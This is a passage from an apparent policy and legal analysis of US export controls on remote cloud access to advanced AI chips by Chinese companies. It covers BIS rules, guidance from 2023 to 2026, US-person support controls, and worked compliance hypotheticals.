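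The computing time needs no license under section 744.23, even if the provider knows what the engineers are simulating, because the provider does not send the chipmaker any item. BIS confirmed in 2023 that section 744.23 does not apply even to physical goods if they are not subject to the EAR.

The vendor may need a license to supply the design software, depending on how it delivers the program. If the chipmaker downloads the program, the vendor exports it and needs a license. Even a vendor that doesn't know what the plant makes needs one if the program is in Category 3. But if the program stays on the vendor's servers and the engineers use it through a browser, BIS's 2014 opinion implies that the vendor has not exported it, although the engineers can design the same chip.

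A vendor that sells access to its software by subscription may also send a small program for the engineers' own computers, or unpublished technical instructions. The control covers any item subject to the EAR, so the vendor could need a license for these even if the main program never leaves its servers.

According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, BIS clarified its controls on software keys, which unlock a program, in December 2024. A new key that a vendor sends for a program already installed in Shanghai therefore might not be exempt. It is less clear whether a login for a program that stays in Singapore would count as a key.

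The earlier sale of the servers to the Singapore provider is also hard to classify. The server maker might know that the provider was buying them for this chipmaker. BIS told commenters that an exporter needs a license if it knows that an item is ultimately destined for a restricted use, even if other manufacturers handle it first. On a broad reading, a server in Singapore that runs simulations for the Shanghai plant is being used to develop chips at that plant. The narrower reading seems more natural, because in the supply chains BIS discussed, some physical product eventually reached China, and here none does.

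A careful vendor could therefore do much of this work for the plant without needing a license under section 744.23. If its staff were US persons, it would also have to consider the separate control on their support for chipmaking.

### The license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers

BIS also restricted AI chip sales based on who the buyer was. Before November 2023, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could set up a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia, where deliveries needed no license, and buy them there. BIS ended this by adding paragraph (a)(3) to section 744.23. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a license to supply advanced computing items to any company that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company operated. The requirement covered chips under 3A090.a and 3A090.b, computers containing them, and products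 under related entries.

To comply, a seller has to find out who owns its customer. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace ownership up to the ultimate beneficial owner, since the parent may not be identifiable from the address on an order. Tracing ownership is fairly simple for a subsidiary that bears its parent's name, but much harder for a front company set up to hide the connection.

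The license requirement did not stop Chinese-headquartered companies from renting the chips. In 2024, any seller would have needed a license to supply 8,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company's Malaysian subsidiary. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could have bought the same number without a license and rented them to the subsidiary, or directly to the parent in China, to train a model. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, noted that companies such as Huawei could train models this way in overseas data centers with legitimate access to the chips.

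Treating buyers and renters differently made some sense, because a buyer can resell chips or smuggle them into China, while a renter never possesses them and loses access if the provider ends the contract. However, BIS was also worried about what Chinese companies could do with AI models, and a renter can train the same model as a buyer. If the subsidiary had leased the servers and moved them into its own building, it would have been treated like a buyer, because it would have received the chips.

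BIS's later descriptions of the requirement leave some room to argue that it covers some rentals. In 2026 BIS described the requirement as covering chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. One could argue that a data center's chips are "for" a Chinese tenant if the owner bought them to serve that tenant alone. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements in November 2026 about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". But the rule in which BIS made those statements, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also presents the control on remote access as new and as an extension of the existing requirement, which suggests that the existing requirement did not cover ordinary rentals.

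### The AI Diffusion Rule and the doubt over enforcement

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "AI Diffusion Rule". It created a worldwide license requirement for the chips under 3A090.a and related items, and added controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Since companies would now need a license for these chips almost everywhere, BIS moved the separate requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers of them from section 744.23 into the worldwide requirement in section 742.6.

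On 13 May 2025, before the Trump administration had enforced any of the rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements in the meantime. But the rule's text stayed in the regulations, and it now included the older requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers. A distributor with an order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could reasonably wonder whether it still needed a license.

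The better argument is that the subsidiary needed a license, because BIS had suspended only what was new in the AI Diffusion Rule, and this requirement dated from 2023. One could argue the opposite, because the only provision requiring a license for that sale was one that BIS had said it would not enforce. But BIS had moved the requirement only for the more powerful chips. Under that reading, the subsidiary could oddly have bought those without a license while still needing one for the weaker chips under 3A090.b.

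In May 2025, BIS also advised exporters to examine a customer's ownership to see whether its headquarters were in a D:5 country, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. This advice suggests that BIS thought headquarters still mattered, although an exporter might also want the information to detect smuggling or military use.

After a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided on 12 May 2026 that the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that the non-enforcement policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress and the head of the GAO. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the decision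 to have little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS wrote in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the November 2023 requirement, now under section 742.6, still applied to the more powerful chips in every destination outside the United States. The non-enforcement policy did not cover chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

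BIS also said that, until further notice, its guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already had. This mattered because a separate rule prohibits knowingly servicing unlawfully exported items. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators" or say when it might give further notice.

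The guidance did not give sellers amnesty for past violations, which fits BIS's position that the requirement had never lapsed. BIS referred readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, through which companies report their own possible violations, and Crowell & Moring advised companies with doubts about past sales to consider using it.

China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the semiconductor supply chain. But trade lawyers saw the guidance more as a clarification than as a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. The guidance did not change the rules on rentals.

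### Claims about chips sold in the meantime

Critics argued that Chinese companies had used the year of uncertainty to buy large numbers of chips. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters on the day of the guidance that BIS had acted after an unsigned paper circulated in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". They wrote that the number of chips exported was unclear, but one chip industry source put it in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on social media that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale".

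The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, made a similar case in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). It conceded that the number of chips was unclear, but pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate. It urged Congress to investigate and urged the Commerce Department to begin revoking Chinese companies' access to unlawfully acquired chips.

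The evidence for large purchases is weak, and the only estimate comes from one anonymous source. The surge in orders is consistent with the critics' account, but American and Southeast Asian companies were also building data centers in the region. Some of those companies could lawfully rent to Chinese customers, so Chinese demand could have raised orders even if no Chinese subsidiary had bought a chip. The purchases may still have happened, and a buyer that expected the gap to close would have had good reason to buy quickly.

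The critics also disagreed about whether the sales were legal. According to Asia Times, McGuire wrote that non-enforcement had potentially allowed the purchases "legally and without a license". FDD called them illicit, though it mistakenly traced the license requirement, which dates from 2023, to the AI Diffusion Rule. FDD's conclusion seems to fit the regulations better, since they contained the requirement throughout. But a seller that had relied on the press release would have had a serious defense, and BIS would have had to explain why it waited a year to clear up the confusion.

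Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said that members of the Trump administration disagreed about whether the gap had ever existed. A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023.

Nvidia said that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already imposed the license requirement on it by letter. If so, Nvidia itself needed a license to sell to Chinese subsidiaries despite the confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule. But a letter to Nvidia would not bind the other companies that build and sell servers containing its chips. AMD, which also makes AI chips, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

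McGuire said that BIS had left another gap, involving companies that design chips and have them made by a foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan. BIS's Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 required foundries to make extra checks on whether advanced chips were for Chinese front companies, but it relied on the same worldwide license requirement that BIS was not enforcing. TSMC declined to comment.

The issue was still open in August, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on China press release that quotes a letter to BIS from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar. He thanked BIS for the May guidance and asked for a similar statement about foundries. He wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of controlled dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. He added that many in the semiconductor industry already seemed to assume the foundry requirement still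 applied, but that a statement from BIS would keep others from using the ambiguity as cover.

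## What US persons may not support

Section 744.23 applies only when someone ships or hands over an item. Section 744.6 also covers services, but it applies only to US persons and only for certain purposes. Its older part, the general prohibitions, concerns weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. In October 2022, BIS added a notice about advanced chipmaking in China.

### Weapons and military intelligence

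The US government has restricted US persons' help with foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programs since 1991, according to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). In 2011, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* (2011) still began by barring US persons from exporting items they knew would be used in, for instance, a nuclear explosive device in certain countries. BIS extended the restrictions to military intelligence in January 2021, under authority Congress granted in 2018.

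The government's online edition of the regulations, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, gives the text as of August 2026. A US person then needed a license to "support" any of these:

- work on nuclear explosive devices, except in or by a list of exempt countries;
- work on missiles in or by countries that raise missile concerns (Group D:4) or are under a unilateral US embargo (Group E:2);
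- work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere;
- work on a whole plant for making certain chemical weapons ingredients, outside the countries of the Australia Group, which coordinate their controls on such chemicals;
- a military-intelligence end use or end user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or a country that the United States embargoes or lists as supporting terrorism.

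The definition of "support" covers shipping goods that fall outside the EAR between foreign countries, transferring them within one, or facilitating either. The rest of the definition covers "any contract, service, or employment" that the US person knows "may assist or benefit" a listed end use or end user. BIS's open-ended list of examples includes financing, storing, servicing and negotiating. It does not mention computing, but renting out processors is plainly a service.

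This wording is broader than the restriction BIS described in its 2009 letter on cloud computing, which covered services that the provider knew would "directly assist" a weapons program. A provider now needs a license even if it knows only that its service may help such a program. For military intelligence, the organization itself is a listed end user, so a service that benefits it can count as support even if the service is unrelated to intelligence work. Hosting the organization's payroll system, for example, would probably count.

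BIS explained in 2024 that the term "military-intelligence end user" covered only intelligence organizations belonging to a country's armed services or national guard. It therefore excludes civilian spy agencies and ordinary army units. Section 744.6 also does not apply where another department already requires a license or prohibits the activity, as the State Department does for some military services and the Treasury does under its sanctions.

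### The October 2022 notice on chipmaking

Section 744.6 allows BIS to inform US persons that they need a license for an activity that "could involve" support for a listed end use. In October 2022, BIS used this power to tell the public that certain acts connected with chipmaking could amount to support for weapons. It did so without adding chipmaking to the listed end uses.

BIS named three activities: shipping, transmitting or transferring an item to or within China; facilitating such a delivery; and servicing an item there. All three concern only items not subject to the EAR, because section 744.23 and the item controls already covered items that are. For example, a Japanese-made etching machine with little American content might be outside the EAR, but an American who arranged its delivery to an advanced chip plant in China would need a license.

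BIS later extended the notice from China to Macau and the rest of Group D:5. In the August 2026 text, it covered three groups of items:

| Item not subject to the EAR | Purpose | What the US person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Any item | Developing or producing chips at a plant that makes advanced-node chips | The purpose, and that the plant makes advanced-node chips |
| Equipment, materials, software or technology matching Category 3 entries | Developing or producing chips at a plant whose technology level is unknown | The purpose, but not the plant's level |
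| Certain chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology | Any | That the item is on the list and is going to or within a covered country |

For the first two groups, the plant must belong to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

In October 2023 BIS narrowed the notice. Companies had worried that "facilitating" might cover any office employee involved in a transaction. The revised notice applies to people who authorize a delivery, carry it out or service the item. It excludes administrative and clerical work, such as arranging shipment or preparing financial documents, and activities not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for advanced chipmaking. It also excludes published information, the results of fundamental research, and US law enforcement and intelligence operations.

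Other exclusions depend on the plant or the employer. The exclusion for assembly, testing and packaging in section 744.23 applies here too. Servicing the equipment in the table's last row needs a license only at a plant that makes advanced-node chips. The notice does not apply to individual Americans who work for a company with headquarters in the United States or an allied country (Group A:5 or A:6), unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns most of their employer. An American engineer at a Dutch equipment maker therefore needs no license under this notice to service its machines in China, but would need one to do the same work for a Chinese employer. This exclusion covers only individuals, so an American company still needs a license for its own deliveries.

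These exclusions do not narrow the general prohibitions, so financing a missile program can still count as support even though preparing financial documents for a chip plant is exempt.

### Renting to an ordinary Chinese company

A Shanghai video company that rents 8,000 H100s from an American provider to train a recommendation model is not developing a weapon or working for military intelligence, so the general prohibitions do not apply unless the provider knows something more about the customer. The chipmaking notice does not apply either, because the company makes no chips and the provider delivers nothing to it.

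The result is the same for the Shanghai chipmaker that simulates its etching process on rented servers. The provider knows that it is helping an advanced plant, but it is neither delivering an item to the plant nor servicing one there. If its servers contain Nvidia chips subject to the EAR, they also fall outside the notice, which applies to items not subject to the EAR. However, if an American employee of the provider approved the download of foreign-made design software to the plant, that would be a delivery. It could need a license if the software was not subject to the EAR and none of the exclusions applied.

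BIS limited the notice to a short list of acts that all involve particular items, and the list does not include computing. BIS could have covered every service that helps an advanced chip plant, since it already had the broad definition of support.

### What the statute lists

BIS's power over US persons comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* requires the President to control the movement of items subject to US jurisdiction. It also requires the President to control what US persons do in connection with "specific" weapons, projects and foreign services. The list consists of missiles, nuclear explosive devices, biological and chemical weapons, entire plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The list does not include chips, AI or computing.

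In 2018 the last entry read "foreign military intelligence services", which is why BIS's control on intelligence organizations covers only those of the armed forces. On 23 December 2022, Congress changed the entry to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". Since then BIS has been able to control US persons' services to a foreign army, police force or civilian spy agency, but by August 2026 it had not added any of these to section 744.6.

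The next section of the U.S. Code requires US persons to get a license for activities, including services, that may support the listed weapons and nuclear projects. It also lets the Commerce Secretary inform them that an activity needs a license if it "involves" such support. The Secretary must deny the license if the activity would make a material contribution to any of those weapons or projects.

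Chipmaking does not appear in either section, so BIS had to connect it to weapons. In the introduction to the October 2022 rule, it argued that chipmaking equipment produces advanced chips, which help to design weapons. Modeling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles take a great deal of computation. BIS cited the example of gate-all-around transistors, a new design that makes chips up to 50 percent faster and naturally resistant to radiation, which is useful in defense satellites. It also cited a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile.

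Each step is plausible, but BIS acknowledged that the same equipment can also make chips for commercial uses such as communications and health care. A company challenging the notice could also point out that the statute refers to an activity that "involves" support for weapons, whereas BIS's regulation refers to one that "could involve" it. BIS would presumably answer that it cannot trace individual chips through China's defense industry, and that the statute also refers to activities that "may support" weapons.

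### CSET's proposed extension

CSET described a possible control on cloud computing that would use the same power. After ruling out item-based controls, its analysts called US persons involved in a sale "the only legal hook" in the EAR for restricting cloud services to any customer in China.

CSET suggested amending section 744.6 to require US persons to get a license before supporting the design, development, production, operation or repair of "any item" in or by China, if the support involved a chip or computer meeting the 3A090 or 4A090 thresholds. It said that BIS "arguably" had the authority to do this, and that the December 2022 amendment strengthened that authority.

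Read literally, this proposal would require a license to rent H100s to a company designing washing machines. That activity has no obvious connection to a specific weapon or to a military, security or intelligence service. CSET assumed that China's policy of military-civil fusion created a high risk that advanced technology would reach the military. But if a general risk of this kind were enough, the statute's list would cover almost any service to Chinese industry. The statute's use of the word "specific" counts against that reading.

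The case for a narrower control is stronger. BIS had already said that China used AI chips for nuclear weapons design and military planning, and in the chipmaking notice it inferred support for weapons from a commercial activity. It could have made a similar finding about very large training clusters, or about customers with military ties. The statute also introduces its list of weapons items with "include", which gives BIS some room to argue that the list is not exhaustive. The Remote Access Security Act would avoid the question by giving BIS direct authority over remote access.

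CSET did not recommend the control it had described. It thought the control would be hard to enforce and would mainly hurt American providers, since no other country had an equivalent to US-person controls. It also noted that Chinese customers might get similar total performance by renting more of the weaker chips that the rules did not cover.

### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a two-page policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS (2025) called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions. The agency had determined that access to advanced chips for training had "the potential to enable" military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau.

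BIS listed three activities that may need a license:

- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to any party, such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau;
- making an in-country transfer of chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the transferee will use them for such training;
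- as a US person, providing any support or performing any contract, service or employment, knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it.

BIS introduces the list by saying that these activities may trigger a license requirement when there is knowledge that the AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military-intelligence end use or end user. Without that condition, the list would cover a great deal of ordinary business, including the Shanghai video company's rental. A reader who skips the introductory sentence could easily mistake the statement for a ban on training models for Chinese companies.

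Law firms' summaries did not always match BIS's text. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) included models for surveillance among those that could need a license, but BIS's statement does not mention surveillance. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* described BIS's guidance as an alert about training and inference, but the policy statement covers only training, which BIS defined as feeding large quantities of data into a model while algorithms evaluate and improve its output. Running a trained model for a military-intelligence organization can still be support under section 744.6, because the general prohibitions do not depend on the type of computing.

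The item about in-country transfers makes it less clear whether a rental is a transfer. BIS referred to chips "already in the possession of" cloud providers and repeated that a transfer is a change in end use or end user. A provider in Malaysia that turned its cluster over to a Chinese military-intelligence project would seem to have changed the end use, even if the servers stayed in its racks. However, BIS also wrote of use "by the transferee", which suggests that someone else receives the machines. The statement is probably the closest BIS came before November 2026 to treating a new cloud customer as a transfer, but even if it covered rentals, it applied only to weapons and military intelligence.

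BIS kept the requirement of knowledge, though it could have published a notice that US persons needed a license to help train large models for Chinese companies, whatever the purpose. It had made a finding about AI training much like its 2022 finding about chipmaking. A&O Shearman noted that the May 2025 documents were guidance, not official rules.

### Red flags for data centers

The same day, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gave companies that sell chips eleven new red flags. Most were signs of smuggling, such as a buyer with a residential address or no history of buying such chips before October 2022.

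Two red flags concern data centers directly. One is that the data center cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, which may mean it plans to send them elsewhere. The other is that a customer offering infrastructure as a service "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

The second of these is awkward because renting chips to most Chinese companies was legal. An honest provider with Chinese customers would trigger the flag every time it bought servers. The seller would then have to find out whether any of those customers was training a model for weapons or military intelligence, which the provider might not know either.

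BIS also recommended closer scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. If an H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 of them. BIS advised sellers to get a written attestation that the data center has suitable infrastructure, and to confirm it through a site visit or independent auditors.

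BIS also suggested that sellers ask a cloud provider to attest that it is not giving companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to advanced chips for training AI models. The attestation is broader than the license requirement because it has no exception for civilian models. A cautious seller that insisted on it would be enforcing a ban that is not in the regulations. Sellers could leave the attestation out, since BIS presented it as a best practice, but BIS added that a customer's unwillingness to attest could itself be a red flag.

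### An engineer with a military-intelligence customer

Suppose an engineer in Seattle works for an American cloud company that rents 2,000 H100s in its data center in Japan to a software company in Shanghai. She helps the customer fix a training run that keeps crashing. She knows that the customer is Chinese and is training a model to analyze satellite images. Many civilian businesses analyze such images, for instance to estimate harvests, so neither fact alone shows that she needs a license.

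The customer then sends her a project document to explain a deadline, and the document states that the model is for an intelligence bureau of the Chinese armed forces. The bureau is a military-intelligence end user, and the engineer now knows that her work may benefit it. If she continues without a license, she is providing prohibited support, even though the H100s are in Japan, the bureau has no contract with her employer and she never sends anyone a controlled item.

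The cloud company is also a US person, and her knowledge would probably count as its own because she acquired it on the job. The company would then have to suspend both the rental and her technical help. It could apply for a license, but BIS reviews applications to support military intelligence with a presumption of denial. Work done before the document arrived would not become a violation unless the company chose to ignore earlier signs. BIS warned in its May 2025 statement that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements. Deliberate ignorance would not help a service provider much either, because knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

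Moving the account to a separately established subsidiary in Singapore might not solve the problem. The subsidiary is not a US person, but an American manager who arranged the move so that the training could continue might be performing a service that benefits the bureau. If the parent company shipped more servers to Japan or Singapore to speed up the project, it would be exporting with knowledge of the end use, which is the first activity on BIS's list.

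If the document instead named a client outside military intelligence, section 744.6 would not require a license for the rental unless the work also concerned weapons of mass destruction. Examples of such clients are China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian intelligence agency, and a naval supply command, which is not an intelligence organization. Other laws, such as the State Department's controls on military services, might still apply.

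### The July 2024 proposal

BIS proposed to close most of this gap on 29 July 2024, using the authority that Congress had added in December 2022. Its proposed rule would have extended the general prohibitions to three kinds of support:

- support for "military end users" of Macau or any D:5 country, a term that would include mercenaries and paramilitary forces as well as regular armed forces;
- support for "military-production activities", such as helping an electronics company to develop chips that a D:5 country's armed forces had ordered;
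- support for civilian as well as military intelligence organizations in 45 countries, and for private companies performing intelligence functions on their behalf.

In one of BIS's examples, US persons would have needed a license to provide an intelligence organization with "information technology services to support ordinary business activities". This seems to include renting it servers for email or accounting, though BIS did not mention cloud computing by name. US persons would have needed a license to serve the naval supply command, the Ministry of State Security, or an arms maker that rented computing power to design military equipment within the new definition.

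The 45 countries included some with close ties to the United States, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. BIS planned to review applications for most of them case by case, with a presumption of denial for China. An American cloud company might therefore have needed permission to host routine office software for a friendly government's intelligence agency.

BIS also proposed to exclude some activities, including purely administrative services, certain work for the US government, and the ordinary business of shipping lines and air carriers. The exclusion for carriers would not apply to the older prohibitions on supporting weapons of mass destruction. US persons dealing with a company that supports a foreign military without belonging to it would only have to check whether BIS had named it on the Entity List. They would still have to investigate possible military production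 themselves.

A companion proposal covered police and other security services. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce and State Departments Issue Proposed Rules Addressing Restrictions* (2024), it would have added controls on "foreign-security end users" and on US persons' activities for them. Neither proposal would have restricted the rental to the Shanghai video company, because both depended on the customer's connection to a government service or to military production.

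By August 2026, BIS had added neither the military nor the civilian intelligence prohibition to section 744.6. The comment period was originally due to end on 27 September 2024 (BIS, 2024), but BIS extended it. The Commerce Department's 2025 agenda then set a target of August 2025 for a proposed rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, but that date passed without one. Kreinik's *Commerce Department Publishes Rulemaking Docket* (July 2026) reports that the department's next published plans still included the measure among those expected within a year.

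Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists the 2024 proposal in the agenda as a "proposed rule", but lists another measure that BIS had already proposed, on radiation-hardened chips, as a final rule. BIS may therefore intend to publish a new version for comment before it adopts anything. It will at least have to change the numbering, because the 2024 proposal reserved section 744.24 for intelligence organizations and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS used that number for its data-center rule in November 2026.

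### Proving knowledge, and operators without US persons

The engineer's case was easy because the customer sent her the evidence. A provider usually sees an account name, a payment method and the amount of computing used. It may not be able to see the customer's data, and the customer may be working for someone else. A military-intelligence bureau could hire a contractor that rents from a reseller, which rents from the American provider. BIS would have to show that someone at the provider knew about the bureau or was aware of a high probability that it was involved.

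CSET pointed out that even a broader ban on services would have this problem. The EAR did not require providers to record where their customers were, so providers would be liable only if BIS later discovered that they had known. Providers therefore had little reason to ask questions, although they could not ignore warning signs they had already seen.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes the May 2025 documents as preparation for cases based on probability instead of direct proof. The red flags could help BIS in such cases, because a company that had read them would find it harder to claim that it missed the signs. They would help more against chip sellers than against cloud providers, because BIS wrote most of them for hardware sellers.

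In 2022, BIS concluded that China's policy of military-civil fusion made end uses harder to know, so a control that depended on knowledge was too weak. It did not conclude that the policy makes a military use highly probable whenever a leading Chinese AI company trains a model. If knowing that a customer was a large Chinese AI company had been enough, BIS would hardly have needed to add the condition about weapons and military intelligence in May 2025.

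Section 744.6 does not bind a foreign provider that employs no US persons, even if it knows what its customer is doing. A Malaysian company with an all-Malaysian staff could train a model for the Chinese bureau without violating this section. Any Americans it employed would have to stay out of the work, but their colleagues could continue. CSET expected that a wider control would encourage foreign providers to take Americans off their China sales teams, so American workers would lose jobs and the rentals would continue.

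BIS has more influence over such a provider through the chips the provider buys. An exporter that knows about the bureau needs a license to sell to the provider. In the May 2025 statement, BIS also warned that it could put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". BIS can list a company without proving what the company knew, if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

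Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this threat to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings outside US jurisdiction. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) observes that it could punish companies that had no knowledge of a prohibited use, or whose work had no other connection to the EAR. A listing could ruin a data center that needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips, but the threat is much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs, or that its owner can close and reopen under another name.

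## The 2023 request for comment on cloud access

BIS asked for public comments on its October 2022 chip rule and received 43. One commenter warned that Chinese users could get around the supercomputer control by sending their work to computers elsewhere, "possibly including those in the United States". Allied governments had no matching control, so even members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, might rent out machines as powerful as those BIS was trying to keep out of China.

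The commenter also noted that BIS had restricted US persons' help with Chinese chipmaking but not with supercomputing, and asked BIS to clarify its intent, given the agency's 2009 and 2011 letters on cloud computing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its October 2023 rule that it was "also concerned" and was still considering a regulatory response. It did not discuss the letters, so cloud providers could keep relying on them. It otherwise referred the commenter to a question it posed to the public in the same document.

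BIS did act against one kind of cloud service in that rule. It said the new license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers was meant to stop them from setting up cloud or data servers in other countries to train AI models.

### What BIS asked

BIS asked about customers who use infrastructure as a service to develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. BIS suggested that the models of concern might be identified by their number of parameters (the values a model learns), the computing used to train them or the amount of training data.

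BIS asked what additional regulations might be warranted. It also asked cloud providers whether they could comply, how they would recognize a customer who was "developing" or "producing" such a model, and what would address the security concern with the least change to their business.

The 2022 controls depended mainly on where a chip or supercomputer was going, whereas the new question was about what a customer builds with the chips. It did not mention China or any other country. It would apply to a company training a very large model in Virginia, but not to a bank using the same number of chips to calculate its risks.

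BIS also asked about hardware limits. It was considering exempting some chips from the item controls if their makers could prevent buyers from combining them in large numbers. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves, but only at one gigabyte per second with anything outside the group. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to identify other chips in the group. A buyer could still train small and medium-sized models, but would find it hard to train a very large one.

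In the October 2023 rule, BIS requested information about cloud access but imposed no duties on cloud providers. They did not have to ask customers about their models, measure how much training customers did or report anything to BIS. Comments were due by 18 December 2023, though at least one trade association dated its response 17 January 2024.

### Whole countries or particular customers

CSET distinguished Chinese customers' access to controlled chips outside China from the development of large dual-use models by anyone. On Chinese access, it advised BIS not to restrict American cloud companies for the time being. It thought the most worrying route was through Chinese providers' data centers abroad, and BIS had just addressed that route. It also thought few Chinese customers were likely to seek controlled chips from American providers while the gap in computing performance between China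 and the rest of the world was fairly small. Restrictions, in its view, would encourage customers to use foreign providers, speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient and leave the US government knowing less about Chinese AI development.

If BIS decided to act anyway, CSET offered two options, both based on controls on US persons. BIS could restrict access to advanced chips for all of China, or to all chips for particular customers of concern. The second option would not affect most Chinese companies, but a restricted customer could not compensate by renting more of the weaker chips. BIS could also adopt both.

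Industry groups preferred restrictions on particular customers. BSA (2023), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, accepted that more controls might be warranted for military end users and organizations on the Entity List that used advanced chips for military purposes. It wanted BIS to name these customers and strongly opposed banning remote access for whole countries. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024), Microsoft and the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association, also preferred restrictions on specific entities if BIS imposed any cloud controls.

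A provider can check a name against a list far more easily than it can judge a customer's intentions. A list also spares customers with no known military connection, such as the Shanghai video company in the earlier example. But BIS has to know about a dangerous customer before it can list it, and the customer can then rent through an unlisted affiliate or a new company. BSA raised the treatment of subsidiaries but did not propose a solution. Its suggestion that controls apply only to military uses would bring back the problem a list is supposed to solve, since the provider would again have to find out what the customer was doing.

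A Chinese company would find it harder to avoid a country-wide ban by setting up a new company in Shanghai, but it could still set one up in Singapore. CSET wrote that both of its options relied heavily on "know your customer" checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is, because Chinese customers might disguise their identity or location. This seems right, since neither restriction can do much if the provider doesn't know who is behind an account.

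CSET's view that the problem was small depended on the performance gap staying small. The chip controls were likely to widen the gap, because their thresholds were fixed while the chips available outside China kept improving. A wider gap would give Chinese companies more reason to rent those chips. CSET's advice also left out foreign providers with no Chinese parent, such as the Malaysian company in arrangement B. That omission is easier to defend, because a restriction on American cloud companies would not have covered them.

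### What a provider can see

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) made the most detailed case for using cloud providers as a point of control. Lennart Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and Janet Egan was studying at the Harvard Kennedy School. They argued that a government can control rented computing more precisely than exported chips. A seller loses physical control of a chip once it ships, but a cloud provider keeps the chip, already measures each customer's use for billing, can check the customer's identity repeatedly and can cut off access at any time.

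They rated control over how a buyer uses an exported chip as "none at this stage". This fairly describes what a seller can physically do, but it leaves out the law. The EAR restrict some later uses and transfers of a chip, and BIS can punish a buyer who breaks those restrictions. A cloud provider still has an advantage, because it can stop a prohibited use while it is happening.

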